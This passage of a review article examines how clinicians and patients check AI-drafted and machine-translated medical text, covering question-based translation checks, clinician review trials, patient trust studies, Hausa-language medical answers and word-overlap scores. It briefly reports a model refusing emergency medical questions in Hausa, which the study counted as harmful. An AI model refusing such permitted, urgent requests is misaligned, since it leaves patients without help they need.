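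| What should you take them with? | Food | Food |

A clinician can see at once that the dose has changed. The software can also reduce the table to a score by averaging the similarity of the answers:

AskQE = (1/N) Σᵢ D(Aᵢ, Bᵢ)

N is the number of questions, Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two answers to question i, and D is their similarity. If D measures the words the answers share, the rows score 0, 0.67 and 1, for an average of 0.56. The second row scores 0.67 because "a day" matches, although the frequency has halved, which someone reading the table would notice.

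Ki and colleagues argue that a good back-translation system is unlikely to mask errors and, at worst, will introduce new ones and make the check too cautious. Mehandru and colleagues considered masking a real possibility. If back-translation repairs a mistake, the questions won't reveal it either, because the model never processes the foreign text. The *conducción* example suggests that ambiguous words are a particular risk.

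The researchers first tested the method on COVID-19 texts in five languages, into which GPT-4o had inserted errors. The method separated harmless errors from serious ones fairly well, with average scores of 0.815 for spelling mistakes and 0.496 for changes of meaning. It had trouble with changes of degree, such as "small" becoming "very small". This is worrying for medical use, because whether a patient should wait or return to the hospital can depend on how severe a symptom is.

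Real translation errors were much harder to separate by severity. On biomedical texts that professional translators had marked for errors, the average score fell only from 0.736 for the mildest category to 0.688 for critical errors. The researchers then simulated decisions by having each scoring method accept or reject translations. AskQE matched the translators' verdict 75.75% of the time, compared with 59.57% to 68.85% for the competing methods.

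Despite this lead, AskQE may have done hardly better than approving every translation. A simpler rule in the same test, which used a threshold of five mismatched answers for rejecting a translation, was right 74.19% of the time. Sentences had an average of only 3.4 questions, so few translations could have had five mismatches, and the rule must have accepted nearly all of them. That would mean roughly three-quarters of the translations were acceptable. With another measure of similarity, AskQE's accuracy fell to 63.77%. No people took part in this simulation, so it doesn't show whether the table of questions helps a reader.

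### Four kinds of help, tested on people

Ki and colleagues studied this decision in English speakers who could not read Spanish. The participants were not clinicians, but they were in a similar position because they understood the source text and had to decide whether someone else should rely on the translation. They imagined sharing COVID-19 guidance with a Spanish-speaking neighbour and marked each translation as safe to share or in need of bilingual review.

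The analysis covered 72 people and 20 sentences. Bilingual annotators had judged half of the translations safe. The rest needed review, mostly because of planted errors that altered or omitted part of the meaning. Participants decided on each sentence without help and then again with one of four aids, which the researchers assigned at random:

- **Error highlights:** software coloured the suspect words in the Spanish text.
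- **Explanation:** Llama 3 described the translation's quality in no more than two sentences.
- **Back-translation:** participants saw Google's English version of the Spanish.
- **Question table:** participants saw the AskQE questions with both sets of answers, in blue where the answers differed.

| Aid | Right decisions, unaided | Right decisions, aided | Good translations shared, aided | Bad translations stopped, aided |
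|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| Explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 68.7% |

Before getting any help, participants across all groups shared 73% of the good translations and stopped 51% of the bad ones. Every aid except the highlights improved their decisions significantly. The highlights failed because, as one participant pointed out, someone who doesn't know Spanish can't judge whether a highlighted Spanish word is wrong. Physicians in the 2023 experiment had asked for an explanation of where errors occurred, but this result suggests that marking errors is not enough unless the reader also learns what the words mean.

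The explanations were themselves fluent text from a language model, giving confident verdicts that readers couldn't check. They helped participants stop bad translations but also led them to change a right decision to a wrong one in 13.3% of cases, compared with 7.2% for back-translation and 7.8% for the question table. Participants still rated the explanations as helpful as the other two aids, at 4.39 out of 5.

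The question table led to the highest accuracy, and Ki and colleagues present it as the most effective aid, but the people who received it had also done best without help. Their accuracy rose by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 11.3 in the back-translation group, and the two groups' results with the aids did not differ significantly. Gains in CWA were nearly identical, at 0.206 and 0.200. The study supports both aids over highlights, but it does not show that the questions add anything to the back-translation they are generated from.

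Back-translation improved overall decisions here, though it had not for the physicians, possibly because the material differed. The Spanish translations were written by humans, many with a single planted change, so a good one probably came back as clean English and a bad one with an obvious difference. Google's Chinese translations of emergency notes often came back sounding odd even when they were adequate. Spanish is also closer to English than Chinese is, and participants may have recognized some words. Because the physicians' sentences were closer to hospital work, their result is the safer guide for discharge instructions in Chinese.

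Even with the question table, participants approved 31% of the bad translations. Suppose they reviewed the earlier 100 sentences, 8 of which are wrong. At the study's approval rates, they would hand over 67 correct sentences and 4 wrong ones without the table, and 78 correct sentences and 2 or 3 wrong ones with it. The table would cut the number of good sentences withheld from about 25 to 14, but the remaining errors would still be too common to ignore on a sheet of medicine doses.

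All of these aids except the highlights were in English, for the person sending the translation. Ki and colleagues note that back-translation would not suit someone who reads only the translated language, and that explanations would have to be in that language. Highlights might work better for such a reader, who could at least understand the coloured words and ask about them. The researchers left testing this to future work.

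## Clinicians checking AI drafts written in their own language

In two recent studies, one with real patients and one with simulated messages, clinicians left many errors in discharge documents and replies to patients that AI had drafted in the clinicians' own language. Unlike the physicians who judged Chinese translations, these clinicians could read the text they were approving and had the patient's record to check it against, which should have made fluent errors much easier to catch.

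### A trial in a pediatric emergency department

In October 2026, researchers posted a randomized trial of AI-drafted discharge documents on medRxiv, a medical preprint server. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes the results. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a pediatric emergency department to one of two kinds of discharge documents. Staff assembled one kind from standard templates. For the other, a language model running on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft, which a physician reviewed before signing. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 with AI drafts and 59 with template documents.

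Physicians changed 48 of the 58 drafts. Their success depended on the type of error:

| Error in the AI drafts | Total | Corrected | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added claim with no support in the record | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

If the errors were independent, a difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (P < 0.001). But they may not have been independent. A model that misreads an abbreviation once will probably misread it again, so a few abbreviations could account for most of the 22 errors.

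Some of the 16 may not have been oversights either. A physician could have noticed a wrong expansion and left it because it made no difference to the child's care. Reviewers rated no discrepancy in either group's final physician-facing records as seriously consequential. That is reassuring, but with only 58 AI-assisted records, the true rate of serious discrepancies could be as high as about 6%.

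Families in both groups understood their instructions about equally well (difference −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10). The trial measured "record-concordant" understanding, which suggests that an answer counted as right if it agreed with the record. If so, a family that repeated a wrong expansion from the record would have scored well. The result is therefore better evidence about how understandable the documents were than about whether errors reached the families. The trial did not measure the children's long-term health.

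### Why a wrong expansion is hard to notice

Suppose a physician writes "D/C amoxicillin" in a child's chart, meaning "discontinue". In an emergency department, "D/C" can also mean "discharge". Here are two faulty drafts a model might write from that note:

- **Added claim:** "Stop amoxicillin. Your child is allergic to penicillin." (There is no allergy in the chart.)
- **Wrong expansion:** "Your child is being discharged on amoxicillin."

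A physician who checks the first draft against the chart won't find the allergy there, and one who saw the child may not need to look, because the allergy will be new to them. The mistake in the second draft is harder to catch. The chart does mention amoxicillin, next to an abbreviation that fits the expansion, so the draft would pass a check that every statement has a matching entry. To catch the mistake, the physician has to remember what the abbreviation meant in this case and compare that with the sentence. The author of the note can do this, but a colleague who takes over at the end of a shift may have to work out the meaning.

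Expanding an abbreviation is like translating it, and a wrong expansion can read as smoothly as the mistranslation of "nasogastric tube" as "test tube". It also hides the ambiguity from a careful reader, who might have stopped at "D/C" to ask which meaning applied. ChatGPT's explanations of abbreviations helped it in the tests on Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese, but they are an advantage only when they are correct.

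Omissions give a reader even less to check. In *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from recorded conversations, O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) report that the notes read fluently but can omit facts that would change a patient's treatment. They cite figures showing that 1.47% of note sentences contained invented content and that information from 3.45% of transcript sentences was missing from the notes. Checking still removes many errors. In notes produced by speech recognition, it cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

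### Planted errors in messages to patients

Biro and colleagues tested physicians on replies to patients in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, they recruited 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each physician got 18 messages of the kind patients send through a hospital's online portal, with an AI-written reply to each, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the replies had errors:

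| Error in the reply | Where a physician could have caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelled name of a medicine | The reply itself, or the medication list |
| Outdated COVID-19 vaccination advice | Current guidelines |
| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | The patient's message |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis in a child, treated as a stomach bug | The patient's message |

*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that, for each of four faulty AI-drafted replies to patients, 13 to 15 of 20 physicians failed to correct the error. On average, a physician missed about two-thirds of the faulty replies, and only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty reply unedited.

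The most dangerous of the four was probably the reply about the child. Diabetic ketoacidosis is an emergency in which acids build up in the blood, and it can cause vomiting and stomach pain, like an ordinary infection. The AI gave general advice about stomach viruses, which could have been good advice for another child. Only five physicians flagged the problem. A reader can spot the error in such a reply only by going back to the patient's message and considering a different diagnosis. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), which describes software for finding errors in AI-drafted replies, makes a similar point about omissions, which busy clinicians can catch only if they go beyond answering the message and apply a checklist that nobody has prompted them to use.

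In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. These ratings are more reasonable than they sound, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error.

The sample is small, so if 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true share could be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. Some physicians might also have missed the child's ketoacidosis and suspected a stomach bug if they had written the reply themselves, but the simulation does not show how many because every physician worked from AI drafts.

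### Many drafts go unused

In hospitals, clinicians often ignore the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes live systems in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of drafts. In the system with 17.5% use, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

Use was higher at a large Dutch teaching hospital. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians there for 16 weeks in 2024. The clinicians saw a GPT-4 draft beside each patient's message and chose whether to start from the draft or a blank page. They started from the draft for 529 of the 919 replies they sent (58%). Only 227 replies, a quarter of the total, kept a substantial part of the draft by the researchers' main test, which required at least a 10% match between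 the words of the draft and the final reply. It is unclear how thoroughly clinicians rewrote the other 302, because the typical overlap was 1% by one of the study's two measures and 58% by the other.

How often clinicians started from the AI draft varied widely between specialties, even when the model had identical instructions. Neurologists did so for 95% of their replies and oncologists for 21%. The researchers suggest that some specialties get questions better suited to a standard answer, though they did not ask the clinicians.

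An unused draft can't pass an error on to a patient, so low use limits the damage. A rough calculation shows how far. Hu and colleagues describe a study of 100 invented messages from cancer patients in which about 7% of AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Suppose patients send 1,000 messages, clinicians use the draft for 20% of them, 7% of those drafts are dangerous, and clinicians miss two-thirds of the dangerous ones, as in the simulation:

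1,000 × 0.20 × 0.07 × 0.67 ≈ 9

About nine dangerous replies would reach patients, and the number would double if clinicians used twice as many drafts. These rates come from very different settings. The calculation also assumes that clinicians are as likely to use a dangerous draft as a safe one, which is probably too pessimistic. Still, clinicians presumably reject most drafts for being irrelevant, too long or wrong in tone, and a reply that mistakes ketoacidosis for a stomach bug may have none of those faults.

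### Why the amount of editing does not measure missed errors

Most studies of live systems record how much clinicians change AI drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers commonly use edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the draft into the final text. Edit distance is easy to calculate for thousands of messages, but it gives every changed word equal weight.

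Two physicians might each edit a 50-word draft that contains one wrong dose. The first replaces 20 words in the greeting and closing and leaves the dose alone. The second changes only the dose, from "10" to "5". The first has edited 40% of the words and the second 2%, but only the second has made the draft safe.

In one example from the Dutch hospital, a physician changed both the advice and the tone of a draft. A patient who had been ill with norovirus had asked about sending a stool sample, and the draft recommended waiting until the virus had cleared, which could take up to three weeks. The physician told the patient to wait four weeks and added sympathy, wishes for a quick recovery and an invitation to ask more questions. These friendly additions accounted for far more of the changed words than the longer wait did.

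In the simulation, too, many physicians edited a reply without correcting the error. For each faulty reply, 13 to 15 physicians left the error in, but only 7 to 9 sent the reply untouched, so 4 to 8 changed something else and still sent the error. In the pediatric trial, physicians edited 83% of the drafts but left 73% of the wrong expansions uncorrected.

Many of the edits clinicians make to AI drafts reflect personal taste. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) compared AI replies with those of clinicians in a rural hospital system and found that individual clinicians' preferences varied significantly. Two clinicians could therefore edit the same draft by very different amounts, even if it is sound.

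Sorting edits by subject helps only a little. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 713 edited passages in 200 notes that software had drafted from recorded visits. Clinicians changed details of tests or procedures in 40% of the passages and abbreviations in only 4.5%. The low figure for abbreviations could mean that the software handled them well or that clinicians left its errors in place, since the pediatric trial shows that clinicians can leave most wrong expansions alone. The researchers did not check whether the drafts or the final notes were correct, and some of the abbreviation edits were merely changes such as "right arm" to "R arm".

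Editing can even remove useful content. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues had six Korean emergency physicians write discharge notes with and without AI drafts. According to the urgent care journal JUCM, reviewers rated the AI-assisted notes more correct than those written without AI (4.38 against 4.20 out of 5), but less complete than the unedited AI drafts (4.23 against 4.34). Some of the lost detail may have been unimportant.

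To measure missed errors, someone has to list the errors in the original draft and check which remain in the final version. In the pediatric trial, 20 of the 44 errors in the two categories remained, or 45%. Yesil recommends that hospitals audit their software this way. The Dutch researchers made no such comparison, so their conclusion that the pattern of use implies safety goes beyond what they measured.

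### Fluency, time pressure and deference

Fluent wording is only one possible reason clinicians miss errors in these drafts. They may also be short of time, or defer to software regardless of how well it writes. This deference is called automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it.

Clinicians can defer to AI even when its output contains no prose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product, which only suggested a category on a standard scale. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were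 all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Biro and colleagues suspect something similar happened to the physicians in their study, whose attention may have faded because most of the replies were fine.

Time pressure is an equally plausible explanation. At the Dutch hospital, clinicians who kept much of the draft typically took 53 seconds between opening a message and starting to reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who began with a blank page. The typical draft was about 50 words long, which takes 12 or 13 seconds to read. That leaves six or seven of the extra 19 seconds for looking anything up, although clinicians may also have checked facts while they edited. Overall, using the draft saved no significant time (153 seconds against 157). NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per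 message elsewhere, but opening the patient's record to check a dose could easily take that long.

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* surveyed clinicians who use AI to draft documents and found that they verified 70% of the drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less thoroughly, while those who had seen the tools make errors checked more thoroughly. These findings fit both complacency and a sensible habit of checking the risky passages and skimming the rest, and the survey cannot show which explanation is right.

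The simulation can't separate the three causes because Biro and colleagues did not compare fluent replies with clumsy ones, hurried physicians with unhurried ones, or AI drafts with drafts labeled as a colleague's. The misspelled medicine name counts against fluency as the whole explanation, since at least 13 physicians let through a flaw in the wording itself. Haste, deference, or the ordinary difficulty of proofreading could account for that.

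The pediatric trial gives slightly more information because physicians met both kinds of error in the same set of drafts. They were equally busy and had equal reason to trust the software in both cases, so general haste or deference can't easily explain why they corrected 82% of added claims but 27% of wrongly expanded abbreviations. Fluency can't explain it either, if both kinds of error read equally well. More likely, added claims take less work to check, and a hurried physician may skip the harder check first. This accounts for the gap between the two rates, but not for how much each cause contributed to the 20 errors that remained. The template documents don't help answer that question because templates don't invent claims or expand abbreviations.

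*Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language worsens automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly. Researchers could test it by putting the same clinical error into a smooth draft and an awkward one, telling half of the physicians that a colleague had written the draft, and giving some of them a time limit. If physicians caught the error more often in the awkward draft, regardless of the supposed author or time limit, fluency would be at least part of the reason they missed it in the smooth one.

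## How far patients trust AI-written medical answers

A clinician can check an AI draft against the patient's record, but someone who asks a chatbot a medical question at home has only the answer, and usually no medical training to judge it by.

On the telemedicine site HealthTap, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. A doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which is treated with a tube that drains the air around it. GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, replied that the surgery might help but was "not guaranteed" to. The AI's answer is grammatical and sounds cautious, so a patient would have no obvious reason to doubt it.

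### Accurate and inaccurate answers got similar ratings

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) examines how lay readers judge such answers. The researchers had GPT-3 answer 150 HealthTap questions, and four physicians judged whether each answer was accurate. Based on the physicians' combined scores, 56% of the answers counted as high accuracy and 44% as low.

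The researchers then ran three online experiments with 98, 96 and 100 adults. Each person read ten questions with one answer each, drawn at random from 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and they were equally confident in their correct and incorrect guesses.

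In the second experiment, participants did not know who had written the answers. They said whether each answer was valid and rated the other statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Rating | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| I understand the answer | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| It is trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
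| It is complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| I would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| I would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Readers rated the low-accuracy AI answers slightly below the high-accuracy ones for validity and trust, but the differences could be due to chance (P = 0.12 and P = 0.16). Even if the differences are real, they would do little to protect patients. If a patient received 100 AI answers in the study's proportions, 56 accurate and 44 inaccurate, and kept only those they considered valid, they would keep 53 accurate and 38 inaccurate answers at the rates in the table. The share of inaccurate answers would fall only from 44% to 42%.

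Participants were also about as willing to follow low-accuracy advice as high-accuracy advice. In the survey, they had to imagine asking their own doctor the question, which may have made them more willing to follow any answer.

The paper calls the low-accuracy advice "potentially harmful", but the physicians rated how accurate, complete and definite it was, not how harmful it could be. An answer counted as "low accuracy" even if one physician called it accurate and the other three chose "maybe", meaning the information was debatable or depended heavily on the situation. All four physicians knew that an AI had written the answers, which probably made them stricter. When six other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. So some readers who accepted a "low accuracy" answer may have been less mistaken than the paper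 suggests.

The preference for AI over doctors may have more to do with wording. HealthTap's doctors typed quickly, and one answer about taping fingers contains "iif" and "circulaiton", while the AI's answer to the same question has no typing errors. Shekar and colleagues found no significant differences in length, sentiment or a standard readability score, and concluded that language did not explain the preference. But those measures don't count typing errors, which made health posts seem less trustworthy in the British experiment on misspellings. Readers also said they understood the AI's answers better than the doctors'. Comparing the AI answers with each other is fairer because the same model wrote them all, and their accuracy made little difference to the ratings.

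### Longer explanations and confidence

Readers who cannot check an answer may judge it by how thorough or certain it sounds. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested both cues with 301 people in the United States. Participants saw trivia and exam questions on subjects such as physics and history, each with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

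The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Users do not normally see these numbers. To measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The three models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people reading their ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about reliability that readers could not get from the text.

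People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. The choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, and the models got only about half of the exam questions right, so someone used to better answers would look overconfident. The choice of questions is a weaker explanation for people's difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones.

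In a second experiment, the models wrote nine versions of each answer, combining one of three confidence levels ("sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones and least confident in those with none. But long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on this with a long explanation and 0.57 with none, and the statistical evidence favoured no real difference.

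The experiment does not separate the effects of wording and content. A longer explanation contains more reasons as well as more words, and asking a model to sound unsure also changed its argument. In a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together, the "not sure" explanation included the claim that the carts might be moving in different directions. The versions without explanations come closest to testing wording alone, because "I am sure that the answer is [A]" and "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" give the same answer. But these versions differ in stated certainty rather than fluency, and no participant saw a clumsy version of a fluent explanation.

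Stated certainty can be useful if it reflects the model's actual confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only responses whose wording roughly matched the model's confidence, people's estimates of its accuracy were better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because they did not know enough to correct the model. An accurate statement of uncertainty could prompt a patient to call a nurse, but it would not tell them the right dose.

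### Answers written directly in Hausa

When a patient asks a chatbot a question in their own language, a bilingual reviewer has no source text to compare the answer with, because it isn't a translation. The reviewer needs medical knowledge or a clinical guideline to judge whether the answer is right.

In July 2026, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, tested AI-written medical answers in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. They wrote 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, each in English and Hausa. For each disease, one question asked about treatment, one described an emergency, one invited a dangerous answer and one asked about a traditional remedy.

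Five of the six models were small enough to run offline on an ordinary computer, as a clinic or family with poor internet access might need. They were Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and two models trained further on medical text, MedGemma and BioMistral. The sixth was a much larger Gemini model, accessed over the internet. Two fluent Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines without seeing each other's scores. A correct answer got 2 points, a partly correct one 1, a wrong, missing or unintelligible one 0, and a harmful one −1.

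The small models' average fell from 1.57 in English to −0.03 in Hausa, while Gemini's fell only from 2.00 to 1.75. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the problem is the small models, not the Hausa language. However, there is very little evidence on Gemini. Some of its calls failed, and the small models account for 120 of the 128 scored answers, which leaves eight for Gemini, four in each language. The published averages for the three diseases are consistent only if all eight were about tuberculosis.

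A fairer comparison therefore uses only the tuberculosis questions. The small models' figures here are worked out from the published averages.

| Tuberculosis questions | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Five small models | 1.60 | 0.05 |
| Gemini | 2.00 | 1.75 |

The gap remains, so the conclusion is plausible for tuberculosis. But four Hausa answers are not enough to show that Gemini is safe in Hausa, and the study provides no evidence of how it would have answered the questions on malaria or sickle cell disease.

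An average near zero also combines very different failures. MedGemma timed out on most of the Hausa questions, and Llama sometimes answered in Swahili, an unrelated language. A Hausa speaker would probably not act on either result. Qwen and Llama more often gave harmful answers. Across the small models, raters originally marked 5% of answers in English and 38% in Hausa as harmful. The Hausa figure fell to 25% after the researchers settled disagreements about whether an unintelligible answer to an emergency counted as harmful.

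### Why a lack of refusals does not mean an answer is safe

Many multilingual safety tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests as reliably in other languages as it does in English. That makes sense for a request to build a weapon, but a patient with a medical question usually needs an answer. One of the study's questions came from a tuberculosis patient who felt well after two months and asked whether treatment could stop. Standard treatment lasts six months, and stopping early can lead to drug-resistant disease. Here are three invented replies:

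| Reply | Refusal | Score for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| No, take the medicines for the full six months. | No | 2 |
| Yes, you can stop now that you feel well. | No | −1 |
| I cannot give medical advice. | Yes | 0 |

A test that counts refusals would score the first two replies the same, although the second could do serious harm. A model that never refused could give the second reply every time. Refusals can also be harmful. Gemma 2 often refused in Hausa, and the study counted a refusal as harmful when the question described an emergency, such as a child with malaria who could not drink.

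The raters scored language quality separately from correctness, and Gabriel and colleagues report that a substantial proportion of the failures were fluent, confident and wrong. No patients read the answers, so the study did not measure whether patients would have believed them.

### Telling people that AI wrote the text

Labelling answers as AI-written may not make readers more careful with inaccurate ones. In Shekar and colleagues' third experiment, each participant read that all the answers came from a doctor, from an AI or from a doctor with AI assistance. These labels were assigned at random and were often false. People trusted high-accuracy AI answers less when the label said "AI" than when it said "doctor", but the label made no significant difference to their trust in low-accuracy answers. A useful warning would lower trust in the low-accuracy answers without lowering trust in the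 high-accuracy ones. With only about 33 people per label, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on the low-accuracy answers.

The labels also affected trust in answers that doctors had written. Trust averaged 4.15 out of 5 for answers labeled "doctor" and 3.75 for answers from the same set labeled "doctor assisted by AI".

A larger survey, *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025), asked 1,455 people about replies to patients' messages. They preferred the AI-written replies by 0.30 points on a five-point satisfaction scale, but were less satisfied with a reply when told that an AI wrote it than when told that a human did. Overall satisfaction was still above 75% whoever the author was. The survey measured satisfaction, not whether people noticed errors.

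Neither study tested a label saying that a machine had translated the text. Hibbs and colleagues recommend that health organisations put such a label, in the patient's language, on unreviewed translations. Patients have good reason to want to know, but the third experiment suggests that a general warning might make them doubt correct instructions without helping them spot the wrong ones.

### Patients who distrust machine translation and use it anyway

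Parents who use machine translation often have doubts about it. For *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services*, Ficerai-Garland, Groves and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 caregivers who took their children to a large American children's hospital and between them spoke 11 languages other than English. One Spanish speaker photographed medicine instructions with Google Translate to find out how many times a day to give the medicine. An Uzbek speaker said of its output, "I have to double-check it, triple-check it." A Mandarin speaker said, "I cannot tell whether it's accurate or not."

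The fact that people use a tool is therefore poor evidence that they trust it. A Pashto speaker whose daughter had severe tooth pain relied on Google Translate because no interpreter was available, and called it "our only option". The museum visitors who followed bad translations without much confidence were in a similar position, though with much less at stake. One Russian speaker was less wary and considered Google Translate good enough for consent forms.

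Some patients worry more about how AI will relay their own words. *Understanding Acceptability of AI Triage Tools Amongst Underserved Populations* reports the views of Bangladeshi residents of Birmingham, England, on a tool that would translate their descriptions of symptoms into English and direct them to the right member of a medical practice. They feared that it would mistranslate a dialect word or shorten their account so much that the doctor would miss something.

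Demand for translation is strong despite these concerns. In *Understanding language barriers within patient portals*, all 20 Spanish-speaking caregivers wanted the portal in their own language, and some suggested a translation button. People who press such a button know that a machine is translating, but they may not be able to tell when a hospital has used one to translate a printed sheet.

It is much less clear whether patients notice specific errors. *Is machine translation a dim technology for its users?* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which people read a machine translation from English into Lithuanian. They looked longer at passages with errors, but the time they spent there did not predict how acceptable they found the text. Readers may pause at a mistake without finding the translation less acceptable, though the text was not medical.

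In 2016, Chen and colleagues suggested testing translations on patients with limited English and interviewing them as they read. Ten years later, the London booklet experiment recruited such patients but did not ask them to look for mistakes. The emergency department pilot with Claude measured patients' understanding. A study in six languages had caregivers rate translations, but a rating of a whole text does not show whether the reader noticed a particular error. None of these studies measured how often patients spot a known clinical error in a machine-translated sheet, whether a label changes what they do, or whether doubts lead them to ask a clinician.

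Patients and families may also find it hard to ask about a suspected error. Imperial College London describes research by Ricky Odedra in a pediatric emergency department where staff did not use professional interpreters at discharge, even when there was a language barrier. Staff and families relied on gestures, relatives or machine translation. A parent who suspected an error in the translated instructions might have had to ask about it through the same software.

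A document in both languages could make such questions easier, because a patient could point to a sentence in their own language and the doctor could read the English beside it. In a second part of their London study, Hibbs and colleagues simulated a consultation about myeloma treatment with a doctor and an interpreter. Some participants had a consent form only in English, and others had one with a professional Bengali translation next to each piece of English text. Of those with the bilingual form, 27 of 45 (60%) understood that the treatment would not cure the disease, compared with 16 of 46 (35%) with the English form. The bilingual group was also more confident that they had understood the main points. The researchers did not count how many questions participants asked.

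## Automatic scores that miss dangerous translation errors

Bilingual reviewers are scarce, especially for less common languages, so researchers and developers often score translations with software, which takes seconds. A hospital choosing a translation system will probably see several of these scores.

In 2026, the emergency physician William Mundo and colleagues at the University of Colorado examined whether such scores can show that a translation is safe. They compared the scores with human review of emergency department discharge instructions that language models had translated into Spanish. According to the university's news article *Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Lammert, 2026), the scores frequently missed mistranslated medicine instructions and mistakes involving negation or urgency. They also missed omitted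 return precautions, which tell patients what symptoms should bring them back to the hospital. The researchers added that some software may have difficulty distinguishing "daily" from "twice daily", or "mild discomfort" from "severe pain". One of them, Yanjun Gao, said that a translation that changes "take with food" to "do not take with food" could still score acceptably because so many of the words match.

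The article does not give a sample size, scores or a count of the missed errors, and these examples seem to be illustrations rather than errors from the data. It is therefore evidence about the kinds of error that scores miss, but not about how often this happens. The finding is plausible given how the scores are calculated.

### Scores that count shared words

BLEU, the most common score in machine translation, compares the software's output with a human translation of the same text, called the reference. It looks at every sequence of one, two, three and four words in the output and calculates what share of each also appears in the reference. These four shares, p₁ to p₄, are called precisions. BLEU combines them:

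BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. If the reference has r words and the output has c, B equals 1 when c ≥ r and e^(1 − r/c) when c < r.

Let English again stand in for the target language, and suppose the reference is "take this medicine with food twice daily". A faulty system produces "do not take this medicine with food twice daily". Of its nine words, seven are in the reference, as are six of its eight two-word sequences, five of its seven three-word sequences and four of its six four-word sequences:

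(7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6)^(1/4) ≈ 0.73

A second system produces "take this drug with meals two times a day", which is correct. It shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so p₃ is 0 and the whole score is 0. (Some versions of BLEU use "smoothing", which replaces the zeros with small numbers, but the score stays low.)

The table adds two more translations and a simple version of ROUGE, a score first developed for summaries. This version is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the output.

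| Output | Effect on the instruction | BLEU | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| do not take this medicine with food twice daily | Reversed | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| take this medicine with food once daily | Half the daily dose | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| take this medicine with meals twice daily | None | 0.49 | 0.86 |
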